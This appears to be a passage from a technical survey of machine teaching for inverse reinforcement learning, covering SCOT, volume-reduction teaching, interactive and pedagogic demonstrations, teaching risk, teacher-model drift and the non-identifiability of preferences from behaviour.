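In larger tasks, a sufficient set of demonstrations can be a tiny fraction of the policy. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) describe a game played on a board with six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which makes 15,624 possible boards. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Their learner copies actions instead of inferring a reward, but it also uses a weighted sum, here of a diamond's slot number and its number of edges. Two boards are enough to teach it the rule. One can contain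 two identical diamonds, to show that further right is better. The other can have the best diamond in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer in slot 6, to show that an extra edge outweighs being five slots further right.

Even with a sufficient set of demonstrations, a learner can adopt a reward on the edge of the region, where a bad policy may be as good as the demonstrated one. In the six-cell grid, w = 0 and g = −1 satisfy both constraints, but an agent with those weights could wander among the white cells forever without penalty. Under the true weights, wandering is worth −10. This contradicts Brown and Niekum's statement that a learner loses nothing by adopting any non-constant reward in the policy's region. A learner that picks its weights at random will almost never pick weights on an edge, but one that favours rewards of zero might. Bharti and colleagues avoid the problem by having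 their learner treat each demonstrated action as strictly better than the alternatives.

### Reducing the volume of possible rewards

An earlier method, from *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012), measures what the learner still doesn't know by the volume of the region of weights that satisfy every constraint so far. The algorithm estimates this volume by drawing random weights from a cube and finding the share that falls in the region. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this share the most, until the share is small enough.

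On a map with two routes to a goal, the algorithm chose a single demonstration that started where the routes were about equally good. When dark and light ground carried the same penalty, the two routes were equally long from that point. When dark ground carried a larger penalty, the starting point moved to where the extra length of the light route balanced the penalty of the dark one. A learner shown optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly well in two of the four tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

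Cakmak and Lopes also tested whether people choose such demonstrations naturally. They recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of the four tasks. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also advised to show every type of terrain and to start where the robot had several good alternatives. Participants picked only the starting squares, and the program drew the optimal path from each, so nobody could make a mistake in the task itself.

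Only 5 of the 40 people without advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who received it. Average uncertainty was lower with advice in all four tasks, but the reported t-tests show a significant difference only in the second, while the paper's text names the third. In the second task, advice reduced the remaining share of possible weights from 0.54 to 0.30. The best demonstration would have reduced it to 0.0006. Common mistakes included choosing the longest path and starting very close to the goal. Most people did not choose good examples even though they knew the task perfectly and wanted to teach it.

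The volume measure is flawed when two actions are equally good. Suppose Anna is teaching a robot how much she dislikes walking an extra step, crossing a muddy square and crossing a gravel square. At one fork she can cross a muddy square or walk three extra steps, which she dislikes equally, and she shows the robot both. Crossing the mud implies m ≥ 3s, where m is the reward weight on mud and s the reward weight on a step. Walking the extra steps implies m ≤ 3s, so together they give m = 3s.

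The remaining weights lie on a plane, which has no volume, so the measured uncertainty is zero and the algorithm stops. But the robot still has no information about gravel, and it can't even rule out that Anna enjoys both walking and mud. Brown and Niekum point out that when the demonstrator's policy chooses at random among equally good actions, the algorithm will favour exactly these demonstrations, because they reduce the volume to its minimum, zero.

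Sampling can cause a similar failure without any ties. Suppose a learner knows the signs of eight weights and the order of their sizes. This leaves 1/(2⁸ × 8!) of the cube, or about one part in ten million. On average, only about one of ten million random samples would fall in that region. The algorithm could easily find none, even though the learner still doesn't know the sizes.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

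Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the constraints that define the policy's region rather than measuring volume. It then looks for a small set of demonstrations that supplies all of those constraints.

To see how it works, suppose there is no gravel, and Anna's weights are −1 for a step and −3 for a muddy square. There are four starting points, each leading to a fork where she can take a short muddy way or a longer dry one. Ignoring discounting, her choices imply these constraints:

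| Starting point | Muddy squares on the short way | Extra steps on the dry way | Anna's choice | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 1 | 2 | Dry | m ≤ 2s |
| Mill | 1 | 4 | Muddy | m ≥ 4s |
| Church | 2 | 2 | Dry | m ≤ s |
| School | 1 | 8 | Muddy | m ≥ 8s |

SCOT starts with the true weights and computes the optimal policy, which gives Anna's choice at each fork. It then calculates how much of each feature she would collect after every possible action, and turns the differences into constraints. At the farm, the dry way has two more steps and one fewer muddy square. Her choice therefore means 2s − m ≥ 0, or m ≤ 2s.

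Next, SCOT removes redundant constraints, which are those that follow from the others. It tests each constraint in turn, using linear programming to check whether any weights could satisfy the rest but violate it. The farm and the mill together give 4s ≤ m ≤ 2s, so s must be zero or negative. In that case m ≤ 2s implies m ≤ s, and m ≥ 4s implies m ≥ 8s, so the church's and the school's constraints are redundant. The farm's constraint has to stay, because s = −1 and m = −1.5 would violate it while satisfying the other three.

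The algorithm then generates candidate demonstrations by following the policy from every starting point. If the policy chooses at random between equally good actions, the algorithm can generate several demonstrations from each starting point. It records which of the remaining constraints each candidate supplies.

Finally, SCOT repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most missing constraints. The farm and mill walks add one each, so it picks both and stops. The robot can now infer that the penalty for a muddy square is between 2 and 4 steps, which is enough to choose correctly at all four forks. If a fifth walk passed both the farm's fork and the mill's, SCOT would pick that walk first and stop.

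Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with volume reduction on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A learner inferred a reward from the chosen pairs, and Brown and Niekum measured how often the resulting policy took a wrong action.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average number of pairs | States with a wrong action | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
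| Volume reduction, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume reduction, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1,621 seconds |
| Volume reduction, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| At random from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 10.1% | almost none |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.97 seconds |
| SCOT with redundant constraints | 66.74 | 0.62% | 12.4 seconds |

With SCOT, the learner chose wrong actions in about 0.5 states per grid, compared with 15 for the best version of volume reduction. Much of this gap arose because volume reduction stopped too early, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with 17 pairs. The random pairs are a fairer comparison because there were about as many of them as SCOT chose. They led to wrong actions in about 8 states per grid, so SCOT's choice of pairs made a large difference. The average loss of reward was 0.001 for SCOT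 and 0.015 for random pairs, a smaller difference in absolute terms because many of the wrong actions reduced the reward only slightly.

Ties don't fully explain why volume reduction stopped early. In another test, on 6-by-6 grids, the demonstrator always chose the same action in each state, so no ties appeared in the demonstrations. Volume reduction still picked too few demonstrations when there were 10 or more features.

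### How close SCOT comes to the smallest set

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. This can't be literally true, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63 and no sufficient set can be smaller than the minimum. It is also false if it means SCOT needs at most 1/0.63 (about 1.58) times the minimum. They base their proof on general results about greedy algorithms, which give two different guarantees.

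Two bounds apply to SCOT because it is a greedy algorithm. If it stops after k demonstrations, it has covered at least 63 percent as many constraints as the best k demonstrations could. When it has to cover every constraint, as it normally does, the logarithmic bound mentioned earlier for teaching sets applies. If no demonstration supplies more than n constraints, SCOT needs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum number of demonstrations.

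SCOT can choose more than 1.58 times the minimum number of demonstrations. Suppose a policy has 30 essential constraints, arranged in two rows of 15. Two of the available demonstrations each supply one whole row, so the minimum is two. Four others supply 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints. These four do not overlap, and each draws half its constraints from each row. SCOT picks the group of 16 first because it supplies more than a whole row. Each row then has 7 constraints left, so SCOT picks the group of 8. Next it picks the group of 4, when each row has 3 left, and finally the group of 2, when each row has 1 left. It uses four demonstrations, twice the minimum. Its first two picks cover 24 of the 30 constraints, or 80 percent, so the 63 percent guarantee still holds.

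Such a task needs at least three features. With only two, the region is a wedge with at most two edges, so finding the smallest set is easy unless there are ties. Bharti and colleagues show that with three or more features, the region can have any number of sides, and prove that finding the smallest set for their learner is NP-hard. Their greedy method has a logarithmic guarantee that depends on the number of actions, because a single state can supply only one essential constraint for each alternative action.

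The same reasoning applies to the 9-by-9 grids. With four actions, each pair supplies at most three constraints, so SCOT uses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, times as many pairs as the smallest set that covers the same constraints. SCOT used 17.16 pairs on average, so the smallest set must average at least about 9.4 pairs.

Cakmak and Lopes correctly apply the 63 percent figure to a fixed number of demonstrations. Their result is a reasonable bound on the volume removed, but it only loosely limits the volume that remains. If the best set removes 99.9 percent of the possible weights, the greedy set is guaranteed to remove only about 63 percent.

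The lack of a tight bound also matters when SCOT is used as a benchmark. Brown and Niekum used 100 random 10-by-10 grids to compare it with learners that choose their own questions. The strategy that asked about states where the learner might plausibly lose the most reward came close to SCOT. Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a lower bound on the number of questions needed, but a greedy set can be larger than the smallest one, so a better sequence of questions may exist.

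### What the method assumes

SCOT needs the transition probabilities, or good estimates of what follows from each action, to calculate the feature totals. The learner also needs them to draw the same conclusions and to plan with the reward it infers. Both must use the same features. If Anna avoids a path because of a barking dog and the robot has no feature for dogs, it will attribute her choice to something else.

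The demonstrations must also be free of errors. Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL methods enforce the half-space constraints, assuming the demonstrator always takes an optimal action. A single mistake can rule out the true preferences. If Anna absent-mindedly took the muddy way at the farm, the robot would conclude that crossing a muddy square is no worse than taking 2 steps, and no later demonstration could bring the true value of 3 back into the region.

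Finally, success means only that the learner has the right policy for the same task. Suppose the robot has inferred that Anna would walk up to 2.2 extra steps to avoid a muddy square, which fits all her choices in the table. At a new fork, she can cross two muddy squares or walk five extra steps. Anna would take the dry way, because she would walk up to 6 extra steps to avoid two muddy squares. The robot would lead her through the mud, because it puts her limit at 4.4.

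*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* addresses this limit by extending SCOT to several environments. The algorithm first picks environments that supply different constraints, then chooses feedback within them that takes little effort to give. This feedback can include demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. With the same budget, the learner lost much less reward in unfamiliar environments than when the teacher chose uniformly at random.

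Different learners may also need different demonstrations. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) gives an example with two learners that are identical, except that one action always works for the first and only sometimes works for the second. If the action works often enough for the second learner, the same demonstration is best for both. Otherwise the second learner should choose a different action, so it needs its own demonstration even though it is learning the same reward.

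### Adapting to the learner's progress

SCOT chooses every demonstration before the lesson begins. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a teacher who checks the learner's current policy before choosing what to show next, as a driving instructor might practise parking with a student who can't yet park.

The learner compares the features in each demonstration with those it would expect to collect itself from the same starting point, and adjusts its weights by a fraction η of the difference. It doesn't treat demonstrations as strict constraints. Suppose the robot's weight on mud is −1, it would expect to cross two muddy squares, and Anna crosses none. If η = 0.5, the weight falls by 1, to −2. If neither of them would cross any mud, the weight doesn't change.

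The first version of the teacher knows the learner's weights and update rule, and at each step it picks the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the loss of reward the teacher will accept. Halving ε therefore adds a roughly fixed number of demonstrations. The proof requires that some available demonstration always moves the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's reward function can produce a policy close to the teacher's.

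A second version of the teacher doesn't have access to the update rule and has to test the learner at intervals. It picks the demonstration for which the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's. In a driving simulation, the learner could already avoid cars and stones, and the teacher mostly chose demonstrations involving grass, pedestrians and a lane reserved for shared cars. The learner improved much faster than one that saw demonstrations in random order.

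The same strategy failed when the learner could not represent the true reward. In another version of the simulation, driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present, and a learner with a linear reward function couldn't capture this exception. The teacher kept returning to the reserved lane because the learner kept getting it wrong, and the overall results were worse than with random teaching. With a more flexible reward function, the learner again learned faster than it did from random demonstrations.

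Yengera and colleagues found a rule that requires neither the learner's update rule nor the true reward function. The teacher shows the demonstration with the highest value of

probability under the teacher's policy / probability under the learner's policy.

Suppose the teacher would take one route with probability 0.9 and the learner would take it with probability 0.8, a ratio of about 1.1. If the probabilities for a second route are 0.6 and 0.1, the ratio is 6, so the teacher shows the second route. For learners with linear rewards in environments without chance, the number of demonstrations again provably grows with log(1/ε), where ε now measures the error in the weights. This result also requires a sufficiently rich set of demonstrations.

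In the driving simulation, this rule consistently taught faster than random order and faster than SCOT, which continued with random demonstrations after showing its chosen set. The comparison disadvantaged SCOT because the true reward was not linear and the learner changed its weights only a little after each demonstration. Such a learner needs repetition, which SCOT is designed to avoid. The adaptive teacher could also return to a skill when the learner began to lose it.

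### When the learner is a person

A robot can use the same methods to teach its own policy to people. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested SCOT this way with three simple games. In one game, the penalty for a muddy square was three times the penalty for a step, as it is for Anna. After watching the demonstrations, participants had to find the best path in new layouts.

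In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations in each game. Those who saw the highly informative demonstrations chosen by SCOT found the best path in 61 percent of the tests, compared with 65 percent for demonstrations with a medium amount of information and 67 percent for those with little. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants also tended to rate demonstrations with more information, by SCOT's measure, as less informative.

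The smaller the region of possible rewards a path left open, the harder people found that path to work out. Across both studies, participants solved 89 percent of tests with large regions, 68 percent with medium regions and 36 percent with small ones. A path that separates very similar rewards is useful to a learner that calculates exactly, but people may not notice the small difference in total reward that makes it informative. Some participants also seemed to memorise the movements instead of inferring a reward.

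A second study, with 108 people, used five demonstrations per game. Removing visual clutter and keeping successive layouts similar raised the success rate on the hardest tests from 31 to 45 percent. Neither change affects what an ideal IRL learner could infer from a demonstration, so SCOT's selection criterion does not favor them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) also selects demonstrations for people by the rewards they rule out, but arranges them in batches that each teach one idea, such as the penalty for crossing mud.

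## Matching what the teacher and the learner assume about each other

SCOT chose paths for a learner that calculates exactly, and people often missed what made those paths informative. The same action can teach one learner a lot and another almost nothing, because whether it distinguishes two preferences depends partly on how the learner expects the demonstrator to behave.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A literal demonstrator tries to do the task well, whereas a pedagogic demonstrator chooses actions for what they will teach the robot. Suppose Anna is the demonstrator and both routes are equally quick. If the grass is off limits, she keeps to the pavement whether she is literal or pedagogic. If the grass is allowed, a literal Anna takes each route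 half the time, while a pedagogic Anna always walks on the grass to show the robot that it may do so.

The robot starts with even odds. The table gives the probability that it assigns to the grass being fine after watching her once:

| What Anna does | Robot that expects a literal Anna | Robot that expects a pedagogic Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the grass | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps to the pavement | 1/3 | 0 |

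A literal Anna is twice as likely to keep to the pavement when the grass is off limits, so a robot that expects her to be literal and sees her on the pavement puts the odds at 2 to 1 that the grass is off limits. A robot that expects her to be pedagogic reasons that she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so it is certain that the grass is off limits.

If Anna is pedagogic and the robot expects her to be literal, the robot learns less from her walk on the pavement than it could, but its beliefs still move toward the truth. If she is literal and the robot expects her to be pedagogic, then in half of the cases where the grass is fine, the robot becomes certain that the grass isn't fine. A Bayesian learner can't recover from this, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

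### How people show a task

*Showing versus Doing* models a pedagogic demonstrator by starting from a learner that expects ordinary behaviour. After seeing the path j, this learner would assign probability P(R | j) to the reward R. To teach R, the demonstrator chooses j with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, so a larger α means a stronger preference for the most informative path. To show that walking on the grass is fine, Anna would walk on it 75 percent of the time with α = 1 and about 96 percent with α = 3. The same principle makes 2, 18 and 202 better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

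To compare the model with human behavior, the researchers first had 59 people move through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for each goal they reached. The other, the teaching group, earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals could be reached by a less ambiguous path, which was consistent with fewer of the rival goals. The teaching group took this path on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the teaching group swerved more often on the way, perhaps to signal that they were now heading straight for it.

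In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the demonstrators knew which. People who were teaching visited more colours and often looped over the safe ones. On average, they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. Both groups earned about the same, since extra steps on safe tiles didn't reduce their score. The experiment therefore shows that people use signals that lose them little or no reward, but not how much reward they would give up to teach.

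The researchers also gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task. It still inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were teaching.

### A learner that expects informative demonstrations

A learner that does expect teaching can also draw conclusions from what the demonstrator chose not to show. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum propose an algorithm called BIO-IRL (Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL), which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal. For each candidate reward, BIO-IRL multiplies the probability of the demonstrated actions by

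exp(−λ × gap).

To find the gap, the learner runs SCOT to work out what a good teacher would have shown if the candidate were the true reward, and takes as many of those demonstrations as it has received. It then scores both SCOT's set and the received set from 0 to 1 on how closely they match the constraints of the whole policy. The gap is the difference between the two scores. λ reflects the learner's confidence that the demonstrator chose informative examples, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

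Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black states and a single demonstrated path. Several policies fit the path, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy of someone who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. Someone who always preferred black would have taught that preference better by starting at the far left and walking to the far right.

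They also simulated a robot learning which of four bins a person wanted balls sorted into. BIO-IRL learned more efficiently than ordinary Bayesian IRL from the same demonstrations. But SCOT had chosen those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct. The assumption was also very strong. With λ = 100, as in this test, a gap of just 0.05 divides a candidate's odds by about 150. If a person had started wherever the ball happened to be, the same algorithm would have treated the starting point as a deliberate clue to their preferences.

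### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan object to assuming by default that people are teaching. Let U(H, R) be the reward that a human policy H and a robot policy R earn together. H₀ is the literal human, and R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀. H₁ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does, and R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

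From left to right, the inequalities hold because R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ improves on H₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. So in any task where the human and robot share a reward, mistaking a teacher for a literal demonstrator is never worse than mistaking a literal demonstrator for a teacher.

Suppose that the robot can later take a shortcut across the grass, which gains 4 points if the grass is fine and loses 1 point if it is off limits. A robot that gives the grass a one-in-three chance will take the shortcut, because 4 × 1/3 is more than 1 × 2/3. The average results are:

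| | Robot expects a literal Anna | Robot expects a pedagogic Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is pedagogic | 1.5 | 2 |
| Anna is literal | 1.5 | 1 |

The designer has to choose a robot without knowing what Anna will do, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to build. If she is pedagogic with probability q, a robot that expects teaching earns 1 + q on average, so in this example it is the better choice when q is above 1/2.

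Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, where each robot had to pick the true reward out of eight possibilities. As the theorem predicts, accuracy was significantly lower when the robot expected teaching from literal people than when it expected literal behaviour from people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the robot that expected teaching was slightly less accurate than the one that expected literal behaviour, although this difference was not significant.

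Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The behavior of 30 percent of these people fit the literal model better than the pedagogic model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten points, to 90 percent, but it was still more accurate than the other robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. Real people must therefore depart from the model in other ways too.

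A robot with a better model of people did not infer the teaching group's rewards any more accurately. Its model blended the literal and pedagogic models and predicted the group's actions far better than either one alone.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small counterexample, which fits Anna and Ben. Suppose a record contains nine outings by people with one or the other's preferences:

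| | Bakery | Stroll | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Anna's preferences | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with Ben's preferences | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly assumes that people like Ben stroll two thirds of the time and go to the park one third of the time. The accurate model gives the actions in the record four times the probability that the other one does. But both models identify the person correctly from a visit to the bakery or the park, so only the three strolls matter for inference. If the learner starts with even odds, the accurate model gives each stroll a 1/2 chance of being Ben's type, while the inaccurate one gives it 2/3, which happens to be the true share. The inaccurate model therefore gives the right answers for all nine outings a probability of 4/27, or 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate one. (Milli and Dragan's printed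 figure contains an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

The reversal in this example comes from the prior. Ben's type is twice as common in the record, and a learner that started with those odds would do better with the accurate model. In general, though, a model can predict more accurately by capturing habits unrelated to preferences, such as which side of the street people walk on, while mispredicting the few actions that reveal what they want.

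Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. Their data come from one small task, but the theorem gives a good reason to be cautious about assuming that demonstrators are teaching when their habits are unknown. A robot may still do better to assume this if its owner has learned how to teach it.

### When the learner can't perceive what matters

A teacher can know exactly how a learner reasons and still fail to teach it if they perceive the world differently. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. Let w be the feature weights of the true reward, scaled to length 1. The learner perceives only some of the features, or only certain combinations of them. The teaching risk is

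ρ = max w·v,

where v ranges over all changes in the features, of length at most 1, that the learner can't perceive. It is 0 if no such change affects the reward, and 1 if the learner perceives nothing relevant.

Suppose Anna's weights are −0.6 for a muddy square and −0.8 for a barking dog. A robot that detects mud but not dogs has a teaching risk of 0.8. A robot that counts nuisances without telling mud from dogs has a risk of about 0.14, because swapping a muddy square for a dog makes little difference to her.

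If the learner matches the teacher in everything it perceives, the difference between their true rewards is at most the risk ρ times the distance between their feature totals. A low risk therefore guarantees good results. In simulations, learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound tends to be pessimistic.

When the risk is high, the optimal policy may not be the safest one to demonstrate. Haug and colleagues give an example with five squares in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner notices only whether it is on the middle square. The optimal policy heads right and then moves back and forth between the last two squares. Heading left and moving between the first two squares looks the same to this learner, but would lose 0.75 per step in the long run. If the teacher instead moves between the middle square and the one to its right, a learner that picks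 the mirror image loses only 0.25 per step. This protects only against the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to go either way, both demonstrations lead to an average reward of zero.

A more lasting solution is to change what the learner perceives, such as by installing a sensor in a robot or pointing something out to a person. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In simulated grids, it did consistently better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with every possible feature and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

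Explaining things in words may not solve the problem. *Show or Tell?* uses a teaching game to test what happens when the teacher and learner perceive different things. The mismatch affected language more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances.

### One demonstration for several learners

Learners with different abilities may need different demonstrations, as in the earlier example from *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*. The paper proves that a teacher can use the same demonstrations for a whole class only if the true reward leads to the same optimal policy for every learner. Suppose Anna shows two delivery robots the way to her door. The steps are quickest for the robot with legs, and the ramp is quickest for the robot with wheels. If she takes the steps, the wheeled robot will conclude that it should take them too. Yes-or-no rules are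 easier to teach to a mixed class, because giving more examples always works.

The result depends on how the learners interpret the demonstration. In the proof, each learner treats every demonstrated action as the best one for itself. If the wheeled robot knew that Anna was demonstrating for a robot with legs, it could infer that she wants a quick delivery and then take the ramp.

For learners without this knowledge, the researchers propose showing the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone and teaching the rest to each learner separately. In one simulation, a teacher shows two learners how to brush their teeth, but one of them can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. When the teacher gave both learners the demonstrations designed for one of them, the average loss of value was 4 or 50 percent, depending on which learner they were designed for. The combined method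 lost nothing and needed 11 percent fewer demonstrations than two separate lessons. In randomly generated environments, it saved about 30 percent of the demonstrations. It saved none in a lesson on addition, where the two learners needed completely different steps.

### Keeping up with what the learner knows

A teacher needs to know what a learner has already learned as well as how it reasons. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) study people who teach a robot by showing it pairs of arrangements, such as two ways of laying a table, and indicating which is better. Each pair rules out the reward weights that would favour the rejected arrangement. A pair that rules out half of the weights the robot still considers possible conveys one bit, and a pair that rules out three quarters conveys two.

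When the robot chooses the pair and asks which arrangement is better, the limit of one bit per answer applies on average. Suppose it thinks that one answer has probability m. The expected gain is

m log₂(1/m) + (1 − m) log₂(1/(1 − m)),

which is highest at m = 1/2, where it equals 1. With m = 0.1, the unlikely answer would convey 3.3 bits, but the average is only 0.47. This is a standard result, and no cleverer way of choosing questions can get around it.

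A teacher can convey more than one bit with a single choice because he already knows the answer. When Ben taught the robot his threshold of 613p, his refusal of 612p conveyed 1.4 bits and his acceptance of 613p conveyed 8.6.

To choose the best example, however, Ben has to know what the robot has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni call errors in this knowledge teacher-model drift. Suppose that while Ben was out, Anna taught the robot that Ben refuses 500p. The robot now has 501 possible rules left, but Ben still thinks it has all 1,001. He shows it that he refuses 612p because he thinks this rules out the most. He expects to convey 1.4 bits, but the robot gains only 0.4 bits because it has already learned most of this from Anna.

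If the robot had first told Ben that it knew he refused 500p, he would have started with his acceptance of 613p, which would have conveyed 2.1 bits. Here he needs both examples, so the robot's statement helps only if the lesson stops after one example. Wasted rounds add up when there are many features to teach.

Mirenzi and Admoni prove that, if nobody makes mistakes, drift behaves like a running total measured in bits. Each pair that the teacher misses adds the bits it conveyed, and each true statement by the robot subtracts the bits by which it narrows what the teacher thinks the robot might believe.

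They compare two ways of choosing these statements. The robot can summarise its average belief, or it can choose the true statement that best corrects what the teacher thinks the robot believes. They call the second kind a ToM-2 statement, after second-order theory of mind, which is reasoning about what somebody else thinks you believe.

In their simulation, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The robot had to learn between 10 and 30 weights, and Mirenzi and Admoni counted the rounds until its beliefs were close to the true weights, with an average alignment of 0.8 out of 1:

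| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per weight | Rounds for 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who always knew what the robot knew | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers who knew only about their own lessons | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers who also received ToM-2 statements | 0.95 | 19 |

A robot taught by perfectly informed teachers needed half as many rounds as one that asked its own questions. Drift removed about three eighths of this advantage, and ToM-2 statements restored about half of what was lost. Summaries of the robot's average belief helped with 10 weights but not with 20 or more. In the simulation, though, the robot knew exactly what each teacher thought the robot knew. With real people, it has to assume that they take in every statement and update their picture of its knowledge as it would.

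Mirenzi and Admoni then tested the statements with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed them the correct arrangement. Each person took turns with a simulated co-teacher, which always knew what the robot knew. The person couldn't see the co-teacher's lessons. Everybody taught eight rounds with no statements, eight with summaries and eight with ToM-2 statements. Before each round with a statement, they had to restate it in their own words.

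The study measured how close the robot's final beliefs were to the true reward, and how much the participants' own rounds reduced its expected loss from acting on wrong beliefs. The table shows the advantage of ToM-2 statements, as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between conditions for each person:

| ToM-2 statements compared with | Final beliefs | Improvement from the participant's own rounds |
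|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 (p = .006) | 0.24 (p = .038) |
| Summaries | 0.24 (p = .018) | 0.07 (p = .476) |

These effects are small. If the differences were normally distributed, an effect of 0.30 would mean that about 62 percent of people did better with ToM-2 statements than with none. The advantage over summaries is uncertain because it appeared only in the robot's final beliefs, which also reflect the co-teacher's lessons.

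The participants also completed two blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse those blocks in the paper. Their evidence that teaching is faster than letting the robot ask therefore comes only from the simulation, in which the teachers knew the true reward and never made a mistake.

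## Demonstrators who err or do not know their own preferences

Real people, unlike Mirenzi and Admoni's simulated teachers, make many mistakes, and they are often still finding out what they like. Most guarantees about preference teaching assume that the learner knows how preferences produce actions and that the demonstrator knows θ. The learner can't drop the first assumption, because behaviour alone doesn't show how good somebody is at getting what they want.

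### One policy, opposite preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains everything about how the person reasons, including biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), but is assumed to know it perfectly, so a failure to infer R can't be due to a lack of data.

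Every planner has an opposite, −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If p maximises reward, then −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), minimises it. Replacing R with −R gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R do the same thing in every state.

If Ben is perfectly rational, he always goes to the bakery. Someone with the opposite values, −10 for bread and −4 for the park, who always picks what he likes least would go there too. A helpful robot that attributed those values to Ben would keep him away from the bakery. Amin and Singh's remedy of watching him in other environments doesn't work here, because the two people behave alike in all of them.

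In fact, every reward fits every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and return the same policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three explanations that fit anyone's behaviour:

| Explanation of Ben's behaviour | What a robot would do to serve that reward |
|---|---|
| He wants nothing and follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| He never looks ahead, and likes each action he takes for its own sake | Exactly what he does |
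| He never looks ahead, dislikes each action he takes, and always picks the worst one | Anything he wouldn't do |

Without an assumption about the planner, the robot can't even limit its worst-case loss well. Suppose it must choose between two options for Ben, each worth between −1 and 1 to him. The worst mistake loses 2 points. If the robot tosses a coin, it can still lose 1 point on average, and any other rule can lose more. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that in general, whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

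### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a learner could likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits a demonstrator's actions. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the pair's prior probability.

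A program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy with very little extra code, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table take only a few lines to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The opposite pair, (−p, −R), is about as simple as the true pair, since it only adds two minus signs.

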